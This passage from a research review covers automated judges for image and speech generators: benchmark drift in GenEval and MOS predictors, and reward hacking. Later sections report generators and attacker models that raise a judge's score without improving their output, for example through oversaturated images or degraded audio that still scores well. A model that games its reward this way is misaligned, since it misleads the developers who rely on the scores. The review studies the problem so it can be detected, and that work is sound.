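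As a remedy, Yu and Kang had the large Distil-Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 each rank the recordings. They chose either the recording with the best average rank or the one with the best result when each recording was judged by the worse of its two ranks. The second rule rejects a recording that one recogniser ranks high and the other ranks low. The table shows word error rates when each method chose from ten recordings.

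| Method | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% | 1.83% |
| wav2vec 2.0 alone | 1.98% | 1.40% | 1.72% | 1.70% |
| Distil-Whisper alone | 1.72% | 1.44% | 1.68% | 1.61% |
| Best average rank | 1.81% | 1.41% | 1.60% | 1.61% |
| Best worst rank | 1.80% | 1.40% | 1.62% | 1.61% |

Both combined methods and Distil-Whisper alone cut the average error rate by 12%, but the combined methods' improvement depends less on which recogniser does the grading. With five recordings, only choosing by average rank gave a statistically significant improvement under all three graders.

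Yu and Kang recommend reporting error rates from at least two recogniser families with separate training histories. They tested only one speech generator and had no listeners check the recordings, so the study doesn't show which method's choices people would find most accurate.

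## How agreement decays as generators improve

Developers usually check a judge's agreement with people once, on outputs from the generators available at the time, and then use the judge for years. Later generators may produce images or voices unlike any the judge was trained on. They also make fewer and smaller mistakes, and are so close in quality that a small scoring error can change their ranking. An unchanged judge can therefore come to agree less with people, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift.

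### The GenEval audit

The best-documented case is GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that is still one of the most common tests of image generators. It has 553 short prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, colours, positions and counts from two to four. An object detector called MaskFormer finds the objects in an image. To check a colour, software masks the background and CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, picks the colour that best matches the object. To check a position, the software compares the coordinates of boxes drawn around the objects. This method can reject a correct image of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap too much.

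When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The images came from two generators of that period, one of them Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from a search of existing web images.

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released from 2022 to 2025. Six of them also made a second set of images from prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions. This gave 14 sets of 553 images. Three annotators checked each image against the original short prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and the annotators each accepted. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, calculated before rounding.

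| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
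| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The gap was about three points or less for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues attribute the growth to images that no longer resemble the detector's training data, a collection of photographs called COCO. Toothbrushes in those photographs tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, and when Bagel correctly drew one above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

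Much of the gap could have appeared without any such change, however. Suppose GenEval accepts 80% of correct images and rejects 80% of faulty ones, whichever generator made them. The formula for a judge's observed pass rate then gives

GenEval score = 0.6 × human score + 20

For Stable Diffusion 2.1 this predicts 45.5, and for Gemini 75.9, close to the actual scores of 44.8 and 75.4. With a weak generator, the correct images that GenEval rejects and the faulty ones it accepts roughly cancel out. A strong generator produces few faulty images for GenEval to accept, so wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances. The audit compares total scores, not verdicts on individual images, so a growing gap alone doesn't prove that GenEval became less accurate.

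Generators that people rated almost equally provide better evidence that a judge's accuracy changes. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 95.3% of Flux.1-dev's images and 95.1% of Bagel's, but GenEval scored Flux.1-dev 6.5 points lower than Bagel. That difference is nearly three times its standard error and is hard to explain if GenEval's error rates are the same for both generators. GenEval evidently makes more mistakes on some generators' images than on others'.

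These uneven mistakes changed the ranking. Without rewritten prompts, GenEval ranks Qwen-Image first, Bagel second and Gemini third, while people rank Gemini first. Gemini's human score is only 0.7 points above Qwen-Image's, or about four images, so those two are effectively tied. Gemini's lead over Bagel is 5.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The two rankings still have a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over all eight generators, because the oldest generators are easy to place. A developer who checked only that correlation could easily have missed the errors at the top.

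GenEval's scores also understate how close the benchmark is to being solved. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of images from each of the four newest generators, while GenEval's scores for them ranged from 79.6 to 87.2. A developer could mistake GenEval's errors for room to improve the generator. Papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, much less than its error on current generators.

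Developers have continued to report GenEval scores since the audit. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev score 0.87, ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro at 0.83. But in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li and colleagues report that experts rating how well images matched the prompt gave Nano Banana Pro an average of 8.65 out of 10 and Qwen-Image 3.04. The prompts differ, so this doesn't prove that GenEval misjudged the images, but it does show that a GenEval score now reveals little about performance on harder requests. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) classes GenEval as a legacy benchmark for similar reasons, and *UniEvo-VL* (2026) warns that a score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean an equally large failure to follow prompts.

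### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

A replacement benchmark needs prompts that are hard for generators but easy for the judge to check. Harder prompts separate generators again. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests abilities such as following counterfactual instructions and maintaining physical consistency, Nano Banana Pro scores 23.9 under strict scoring, while the original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) scores 5.5. But such prompts may also be harder to judge.

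Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, keeps each requirement simple but combines more of them. Its 800 prompts have between three and ten parts, each an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. One of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human annotators judged that Gemini got every part right on 58% of three-part prompts but only 4% of ten-part prompts.

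The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's use of probabilities. It asks one question about each part of the prompt. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so no part is left out. Each part's score is the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, assigns to the expected answer.

Soft-TIFA then averages these probabilities in two ways. Take the five-part prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", and suppose the model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.95 for four parts but only 0.2 for the number of pigs:

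arithmetic mean = (4 × 0.95 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.80

geometric mean = (0.95⁴ × 0.2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.70

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of parts that are right. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole image is right, so one bad part lowers it more, especially when the model is confident that the part is wrong. If the model gave a count of "three" a probability of one in ten million, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.76, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.04.

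With the geometric mean, Soft-TIFA has an AUROC of 94.5% against people's verdicts on whole images, slightly better than VQAScore or TIFA with the same model. But its scores are too high. Gemini's images average 44.6, while people found only 31.0% of them completely correct. AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The geometric mean helps explain the excess. If the five answers about the pigs were independent, the probability that all were right would be 0.95⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.16. The geometric mean is the fifth root of this product, about 0.70. It is useful for ranking images, but it is not the probability that an image is correct.

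The amount by which Soft-TIFA's scores exceed human scores also varies between generators. It is 7.0 points for Qwen-Image and 13.6 for Gemini, which widens Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image from 4.2 points to 10.8. The ranking stays mostly the same, although Flux.1-dev drops from fourth to sixth. Soft-TIFA is too strict on one type of requirement, verbs such as "chasing". People gave the four newest generators an average score of 65.0 on these, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4.

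More recent scores come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, who tested three open generators on 400 of the prompts. They used the official judge and a second one from a different model family:

| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B (geometric mean) | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 | 50.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein (4B) | 23.5 | 40.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 19.6 | 35.4 |

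The judges rank the generators in the same order, but the second judge's scores are 16 to 17 points higher. A GenEval 2 score therefore means little without the name of the judge that produced it.

On all 800 GenEval 2 prompts, Qwen-Image-2512 scored 31.8 with the official judge, slightly below the 33.8 that Kamath and colleagues reported for the original Qwen-Image. The experts in *Qwen-Image-Bench* rated the newer version much higher than the original at matching the prompt, 5.62 compared with 3.04. The disagreement could be an early sign of drift in GenEval 2, or the newer version may have improved at things GenEval 2 doesn't test, such as following long prompts. Only human labels for the newer version's GenEval 2 images could show which explanation is right.

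### Older judges and newer images

Kamath and colleagues looked for drift in vision-language judges by running VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three generations of the Qwen model. The table gives the AUROC over images from all eight generators.

| Underlying model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1% | 93.0% |
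| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4% | 94.5% |

With each underlying model, VQAScore agreed well with people on generators released before that model, but its agreement declined on later ones. Replacing an object detector with a vision-language model therefore doesn't prevent drift.

Soft-TIFA declined less than VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues suggest that, for an unfamiliar kind of image, a question about a single part, such as the colour of a bicycle, is easier to answer than a question about the whole prompt. VQAScore was also less reliable on images made from rewritten prompts. With Qwen2-VL, its AUROC was 89.1% for the original prompts and 83.7% for rewritten ones, while Soft-TIFA's was 93.1% and 92.5%.

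Unfamiliar images may not be the only cause, because newer generators probably make subtler mistakes, which would lower a fixed judge's AUROC even if the images looked familiar. The timing supports drift, because the decline began later for the newer judges. But Qwen3-VL came out after all eight generators, so its results don't show how well it judges later ones. Kamath and colleagues accept that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

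### Why strong voices are hard to rank

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict listeners' ratings of speech, tested this problem directly. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with English recordings from 187 speech systems. They selected roughly the best-rated quarter and the best-rated eighth of the systems, and used new ratings from listening tests that covered only high-quality systems. The seven teams received none of the new ratings for training. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and human rankings of the systems.

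| Predictor | Best 25% (46 systems) | Best 12% (23 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Five of the seven teams | 0.67–0.77 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Team T05 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Team T06 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the 2022 challenge, which covered the full range of quality, the best correlation on the same collection was 0.94. Most predictors did worse in 2024, probably because the range of quality was narrow, so small prediction errors could change the order of the systems. Unfamiliar voices can't explain the drop, because the recordings were the same and the systems that teams most often misplaced had all been in the original training data.

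The way listeners used the rating scale had probably shifted too. The baseline's scores for the best quarter of systems were typically off by about a point. People who hear only good systems tend to rate them differently from people who also hear bad ones, so old ratings are a poor guide to the new scores.

Team T06's results show that a predictor can rank strong voices from a familiar collection, but that success may not carry over to new voices. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes the entry now known as UTMOSv2, which reached 0.94 on the best quarter. In March 2026, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, tested UTMOSv2 on 11 recent open voice generators. Its correlation with listeners' ranking for naturalness was 0.12, and the correlation for DNSMOS, another MOS predictor, was 0.09.

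Both predictors gave the 11 voices nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation between voices of 0.12 points for UTMOSv2 and 0.07 for DNSMOS. But listeners also rated six of the 11 almost the same, with averages between 4.04 and 4.11. The order of those six is partly due to chance, so no judge could be expected to reproduce it. The listening test also used Chinese speech, whereas UTMOSv2 was designed for English challenge data.

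Shen and colleagues tried to make the differences between generators larger. Each of these generators copies a voice from a reference recording. The researchers had each one read a sentence, used the result as the reference for its next attempt, and repeated this for ten rounds. Small flaws accumulated, and the output of weaker generators deteriorated faster. Listeners' average ratings for naturalness ranged from 3.81 to 4.30 in the first round and from 1.31 to 3.79 in the tenth. UTMOSv2's ranking of the tenth-round recordings correlated with the listeners' ranking at more than 0.8.

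Most users hear only the first round, so it matters more whether scores from later rounds help predict first-round quality. Averaging UTMOSv2's scores over all ten rounds raised its correlation with first-round ratings from 0.12 to 0.46, but with only 11 generators, even 0.46 could easily be due to chance. Averaging also rewards stability, which differs from naturalness. IndexTTS2 was the most natural generator in the first round, at 4.30, but fell to 2.56 by the tenth, behind five others.

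Some predictors now score synthetic voices above real ones. Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish*, compared six synthetic voices with recordings of a human speaker. UTMOSv2 scored four of the six above the human. DNSMOS-Pro gave its highest score, 4.23, to VITS, the oldest design in the test, and gave the human 3.60. Ozkose and colleagues reason that real speech can't be less natural than synthetic speech, and conclude that such predictors give higher scores to clean, smooth audio than to natural speech. But listeners sometimes do rate synthetic speech higher, as they did in the Japanese test by Takagi and colleagues, so this reasoning isn't enough to support the conclusion. The Turkish study had no listeners, so it can't show whether people would have agreed with the predictors.

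### Comparing collections of recordings

*TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) measures how closely a collection of synthetic speech recordings resembles a collection of real ones. It extracts features such as pitch, speaking rate and the characteristics of the speaker's voice, and compares the distribution of each feature in the two collections. A MOS predictor, by contrast, scores each recording separately, based on listeners' ratings of older recordings.

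The comparison uses the 2-Wasserstein distance. For a feature with a single value, this means sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three real recordings have average pitches of 150, 200 and 250 hertz, while three synthetic ones all have 200. The average pitch is the same, but the distance is

√((50² + 0² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 41 hertz

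The distance shows that the synthetic voice varies too little. A judge that heard the synthetic recordings one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

TTSDS2 also measures the distance from the synthetic speech to several sets of artificial noise and uses the nearest. The score for a feature is

100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

If the nearest noise were 160 hertz away in this example, the score would be 100 × 160 / (41 + 160), or about 80. TTSDS2 averages the feature scores within four groups (general sound, speaker, prosody and intelligibility) and then averages the groups. It needs only 50 to 100 recordings.

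To test the method, Minixhofer and colleagues had 200 listeners rate four kinds of speech from 20 systems published from 2022 to 2024. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking of the systems and the ranking by mean opinion score.

| Method | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube speech | Children's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
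| Speaker similarity (RawNet3) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

TTSDS2 was the most consistent metric. Its correlations with three kinds of human rating averaged 0.67 and never fell below 0.50. A simple measure of how closely the synthetic voice matched the target speaker did better on YouTube and children's speech but worse on audiobooks. UTMOS and UTMOSv2 were of little use outside audiobooks.

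These results don't show that TTSDS2 can rank today's best voices. The 20 systems had mean opinion scores from 1.98 to 3.41, a much wider range than in Shen and colleagues' later test. Two of the top four, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, were also in that test, where F5-TTS ranked in the middle and MaskGCT ranked last. In the Turkish study, TTSDS2 scores were higher for five of the six synthetic voices than for the natural recordings, which suggests that TTSDS2 too may be unreliable at the top of the range.

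TTSDS2 also can't score a single recording, and it can miss a voice that says the wrong words. Its advantage over time is that it uses real speech as the standard, so it doesn't depend on old ratings of obsolete systems. Minixhofer and colleagues built software that regularly collects new YouTube speech in 14 languages and repeats the test. But the networks that extract the features are fixed and could become outdated.

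### When the judge itself changes

Even if the generators stay the same, the company that runs a commercial judge may update it without notice or retire it. Kamath and colleagues point out that several image benchmarks, including WISE and TIIF-Bench, use OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, and its behaviour changes over time. OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. If a benchmark's judge disappears, nobody can score new generators in the same way as the old ones.

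Kamath and colleagues did not measure how much GPT-4o's verdicts had changed, but comparisons between judges give some idea of what a forced replacement could do. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), Claude graded images more strictly than GPT-6 Sol, so switching a benchmark from GPT-6 Sol to Claude would probably lower its scores for the same images. Rankings are more stable, but they can also change. When *MDMR-Bench* replaced Gemini-3-Pro with GPT-5.4 as its judge, the top three generators stayed in place, while Seedream 4.0, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 changed order.

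Kamath and colleagues recommend open models, which anyone can keep and run unchanged. On GenEval 2, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 94.5%, higher than GPT-4o's best of 91.2%. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) also used an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, as its main judge to keep its results reproducible.

But a fixed judge can keep making the same mistakes, and benchmark developers will eventually need to replace it. If they have kept the images from earlier tests, they can rescore them with the new judge and compare old and new generators on the same scale.

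## Optimising a generator against a judge

When developers use a judge's score as a reward, the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, raising the score without improving the outputs. This is called reward hacking. Developers therefore need human ratings or an independent measure to tell whether a higher score reflects better outputs.

### Why optimisation finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score is an output's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. A developer generates ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably better than average, but its error is probably positive too. How much of its lead is real depends on how much the candidates differ in quality:

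| Standard deviation of quality | Winner's average lead in score | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 points | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

These figures assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but when the candidates are almost equally good, as a strong generator's often are, most of the winner's lead in score comes from the judge's error.

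A judge's errors do little harm in a single selection, since the winner is still slightly better than average. They can do more harm in training, because many of them are systematic. If a judge overrates vivid colours, the generator learns to make colours more vivid.

Serious mistakes can also be too rare to show up in tests of the judge. If a judge badly overrates one image in 10,000, a test on 1,000 images has a 90% chance of including none of them. Training on 5,000 prompts with eight images each produces 40,000 images in one pass, and about four of them would be overrated. Each overrated image makes the generator more likely to produce similar ones, so they may not stay rare. The generator can eventually produce outputs unlike any in the judge's tests, and the judge's past agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it rates those.

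### Speech enhancement and PESQ

This can also happen with a judge that isn't a neural network. PESQ, a fixed formula from 2001, estimates how listeners would rate a processed recording by comparing it with the clean original. Developers of speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, still use it widely.

To show the risk of training against a judge, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network to clean up noisy speech, once with an ordinary loss and once with PESQ, an automated measure of speech quality, as the target. The noisy recordings had an average PESQ score of 1.97. Ordinary training raised it to 2.78, and training on PESQ raised it to 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. However, ten audio experts rated the output of the PESQ-trained network as worse than the original noisy recordings.

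That was an extreme case, because developers normally combine PESQ with other training targets. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested this more typical use. Twelve audio experts compared recordings from three versions of an enhancement model that differed in how much weight PESQ had in training:

| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, familiar test set | PESQ, unfamiliar test set | Strength in listeners' choices |
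|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 0.095 |

The last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model, in which a version's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The version without PESQ should therefore beat the medium one in 59% of comparisons and the high one in 85%. PESQ ranks the three versions in the opposite order.

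On the familiar test set, listeners liked the versions with no weight and medium weight on PESQ about equally. They preferred the version without PESQ more clearly on the unfamiliar recordings, which were noisier. Listeners also preferred a second model, SEMamba, without its PESQ-based target. That target raised PESQ by 0.07 points on the familiar test set but lowered it by 0.05 on the unfamiliar one.

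Checking other metrics does not always reveal the problem. Researchers often report PESQ alongside CSIG, CBAK and COVL, three composite scores whose formulas include PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variation in these scores, respectively. A model trained on PESQ can therefore appear to improve on four measures when most of the improvement comes from PESQ alone.

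### Measuring how hackable a predictor is

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, note that developers tend to choose a speech reward for its published agreement with human ratings, or because others have used it. Neither criterion shows how far training can raise the score without improving the audio. To measure this, they used reinforcement learning to train small attacker models to alter recordings in ways that raise a MOS predictor's score. The attackers received only scores from the predictor.

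The alterations pass through a codec, software that compresses and reconstructs audio, and the codec can change a score by itself. Alavi and Williamson therefore compare each altered recording with the same recording passed through the codec unaltered. An altered recording counts as a hack if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score is more than 0.3 points above the unaltered version's.
2. At least one independent measure is worse than for the unaltered version by more than a set margin. The four measures are intelligibility, distortion, similarity of content to the original, and word error rate.

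Suppose a recording scores 3.8 before the codec, 4.0 after it and 4.2 with the alteration. The alteration added only 0.2 points, so this is not a hack, although the full rise of 0.4 points from the original would meet the first condition. Using the score after the codec as the reference cut the measured success rate from 31% to 8% for one modified predictor, whose scores rose by almost a full point when audio passed through the codec.

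Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers against each of four predictors and tested them on 500 recordings. SSL-MOS, the only predictor in the table that is new here, is a simple model made up of a speech encoder, an averaging step and a linear head.

| Predictor | Average success rate | Most successful attacker | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 92% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 25% | 0.19 |
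| DNSMOS | 14% | 20% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 8% | 0.14 |

Developers commonly use NISQA and DNSMOS as rewards. A predictor's accuracy on familiar recordings did not indicate where it would come in this ranking.

Testing a predictor with a single attacker can give a misleading result. Against one copy of SSL-MOS, five attackers that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 0% to 26%. Against a version that Alavi and Williamson had tried to strengthen, the range was 0% to 38%. A developer who trained only the least successful attacker would have concluded that either predictor was safe, so the study recommends training several and reporting the highest success rate. The ranking in the table is more reliable, because the five attackers' success rates ranged only from 88% to 92% for NISQA and from 4% to 8% for UTMOS.

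Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so nobody knows how the hacked recordings sounded to people. UTMOS and DNSMOS gave the recordings that hacked SSL-MOS almost the same scores as the unaltered versions, so many of the alterations may have been hard to hear. The attack was mild, and a stronger or different one could change the ranking.

UTMOS's 6% in particular does not show that UTMOS is safe to optimise against. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, conclude that severely degraded speech can keep a high UTMOS score, and that UTMOS may therefore be especially unreliable as a reward. They judged the degradation by PESQ and by inspecting the samples themselves. They do not think the finding rules out using UTMOS to evaluate systems that developers have not optimised against it.

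### What patching bought and cost

An obvious defence is to train the predictor on its mistakes. Alavi and Williamson collected the successful hacks, trained SSL-MOS to score the unaltered version of each recording higher than the hacked version, and then trained a new attacker against the patched predictor. They did this for three rounds. As a simpler alternative, they trained the predictor on random alterations of the same size, without searching for hacks.

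| Version of SSL-MOS | Success of the same type of attacker | Success with a different codec | Agreement on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 23% | 7% | 0.73 |
| One round | 5% | 16% | 0.69 |
| Two rounds | 2% | 14% | 0.68 |
| Three rounds | 14% | 13% | 0.64 |
| Three rounds against several types of attack | 8% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Random alterations | 2% | 20% | 0.70 |

The last column is the average Spearman correlation with listeners' rankings of systems, over 12 test sets from outside the predictor's training collection.

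Patching helped against the type of attack it used, at least for two rounds, but random alterations worked just as well. The attackers varied so much that the apparent improvement from no patching to three rounds did not hold in every run. Patching on one codec also made the predictor easier to hack through another. An attacker with access to the predictor's internal workings succeeded on 84% of recordings against the version trained on several types of attack, and on nearly every recording against the other versions.

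The defences lowered agreement with people on unfamiliar speech. The broadest defence lowered it most, from 0.73 to 0.55. Agreement fell furthest on noisy recordings, perhaps because a predictor that learns to mark down altered audio also penalises ordinary noise too heavily. The ranking of systems hardly changed on the original collection, so a developer who checked only there would have missed the drop.

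### An enhancer that hacked its reward

The attackers were only trying to raise a score. To see whether ordinary training would have a similar effect, Alavi and Williamson took a small enhancement model that already removed noise from speech and trained it further with SSL-MOS as the reward. The table shows how the model's results on 824 test recordings changed under three versions of the reward, each averaged over three runs.

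| Measure | Unpatched reward | Reward patched for three rounds | Reward trained on random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| PESQ | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Intelligibility (ESTOI, up to 1) | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Closeness to the clean signal (SI-SDR) | −6.1 dB | −5.8 dB | −5.7 dB |
| NISQA | +0.34 | +0.30 | +0.47 |
| UTMOS | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
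| DNSMOS | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

With the unpatched reward, the score rose by 0.26 points while PESQ fell by 0.23. A developer who checked the result with NISQA or UTMOS would have seen an improvement.

The patched rewards look safer, but mainly on PESQ. Intelligibility and closeness to the clean signal fell with all three rewards. Alavi and Williamson had predicted that patching would reduce the number of measures that got worse, but it did not. The fall in PESQ with the unpatched reward also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

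This experiment had no human listeners either. PESQ is a reasonable check here because the training did not target it, but the earlier experiments show that its scores can differ from human judgements. The results are good evidence that the reward and other measures can diverge, and weaker evidence that the enhanced speech sounded worse.

### Training an image generator on three rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account for images in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of three rewards. These were HPS, a preference scorer; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt; and ORM, a vision-language model already trained to decide whether an image matches its prompt.

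Training on each reward improved roughly what that reward measured, but not other qualities. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but images matched their prompts less well. Colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and backgrounds became more striking and less realistic. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse.

The detector and ORM had the opposite effect. The generator's images matched their prompts better, but they were less varied and realistic and scored lower for preference and visual quality. The generator drew simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre, which probably makes the objects easier to recognise. Scores from three other judges, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not improve consistently with any of the rewards.

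Malformed objects and bodies appeared whichever reward Hong and colleagues used. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and one image merged a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from a single prompt, and people had labelled one image as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. The table shows which image each judge scored higher, with ties counted as half correct.

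| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of the 202 pairs, where guessing would give about 101. The detector and ORM each gave both images the same score in most pairs, and were right on about three-quarters of the rest. A detector can recognise a bent racket as a racket, so the distortion doesn't necessarily lower the image's score.

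These results better explain why the faults persisted than how they arose. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, a scorer of image quality, clearly favoured the flawed images, but neither was a training reward. The faults more likely arose because training damaged the images' structure while changing them to satisfy the reward, and received no signal to repair the damage.

HPS's successor, HPSv3, has shown a similar weakness. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), 500 steps of training against HPSv3 produced an attractive, high-scoring image that ignored details of the prompt. People can also exploit such weaknesses on purpose. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that specially crafted images can inflate the scores given by many kinds of vision-language judge.

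### A reward for avoiding artifacts

Hong and colleagues then built a judge for the missing criterion. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of its two possible answers:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the image scores 0.75. The researchers improved the question automatically instead of retraining the model. Using about 200 labelled images, they had a language model look at the wrong answers, rewrite the question and keep the versions that worked best. One of the resulting questions includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic style.

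ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 200 images used to improve the question were separate from these pairs. If they overlapped, the true accuracy is probably lower.

The researchers added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. Their main test was WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images. The table gives its ratings, from 0 to 1, for the small and large versions of the generator:

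| Generator | Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

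Adding ArtifactReward raised realism considerably but lowered the aesthetic rating, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. Adding it to the detector, to ORM, or to a combination of HPS and the detector also raised realism.

The small generator's results are also a reason to be cautious about WISE. Hong and colleagues describe the images from HPS training as unrealistic and oversaturated, yet GPT-4o rated them more realistic than the original generator's (0.45 compared with 0.36). Either HPS training improved realism overall despite the visible faults, or GPT-4o's ratings failed to reflect many of them. The researchers' description would suggest a lower realism rating after HPS training, but the rating fell only for the large generator.

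No people rated the trained generators' images. The study's two other benchmarks, LMM4LMM and EvalAlign, also use models as judges. ArtifactReward is a vision-language model, and such judges tend to be lenient on visible flaws, so the benchmarks' judges may have missed the same flaws it did. The images probably did improve, because several benchmarks agree, but how much better people would find them is unknown.

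### Combining several rewards

The usual defence against reward hacking is to train on several rewards at once, so that an output that exploits one of them is likely to lose points on another. The best evidence that this can help comes from speech. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) trained enhancement models on

reward = DNSMOS + (1 − word error rate) + UTMOS

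and found that listeners preferred the result to that of training on any one of the three.

A sum like this also determines how much a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. If the enhancer gets one more word in ten wrong, the reward falls by 0.1. A rise of 0.1 points in UTMOS cancels that loss, although few users would accept the trade.

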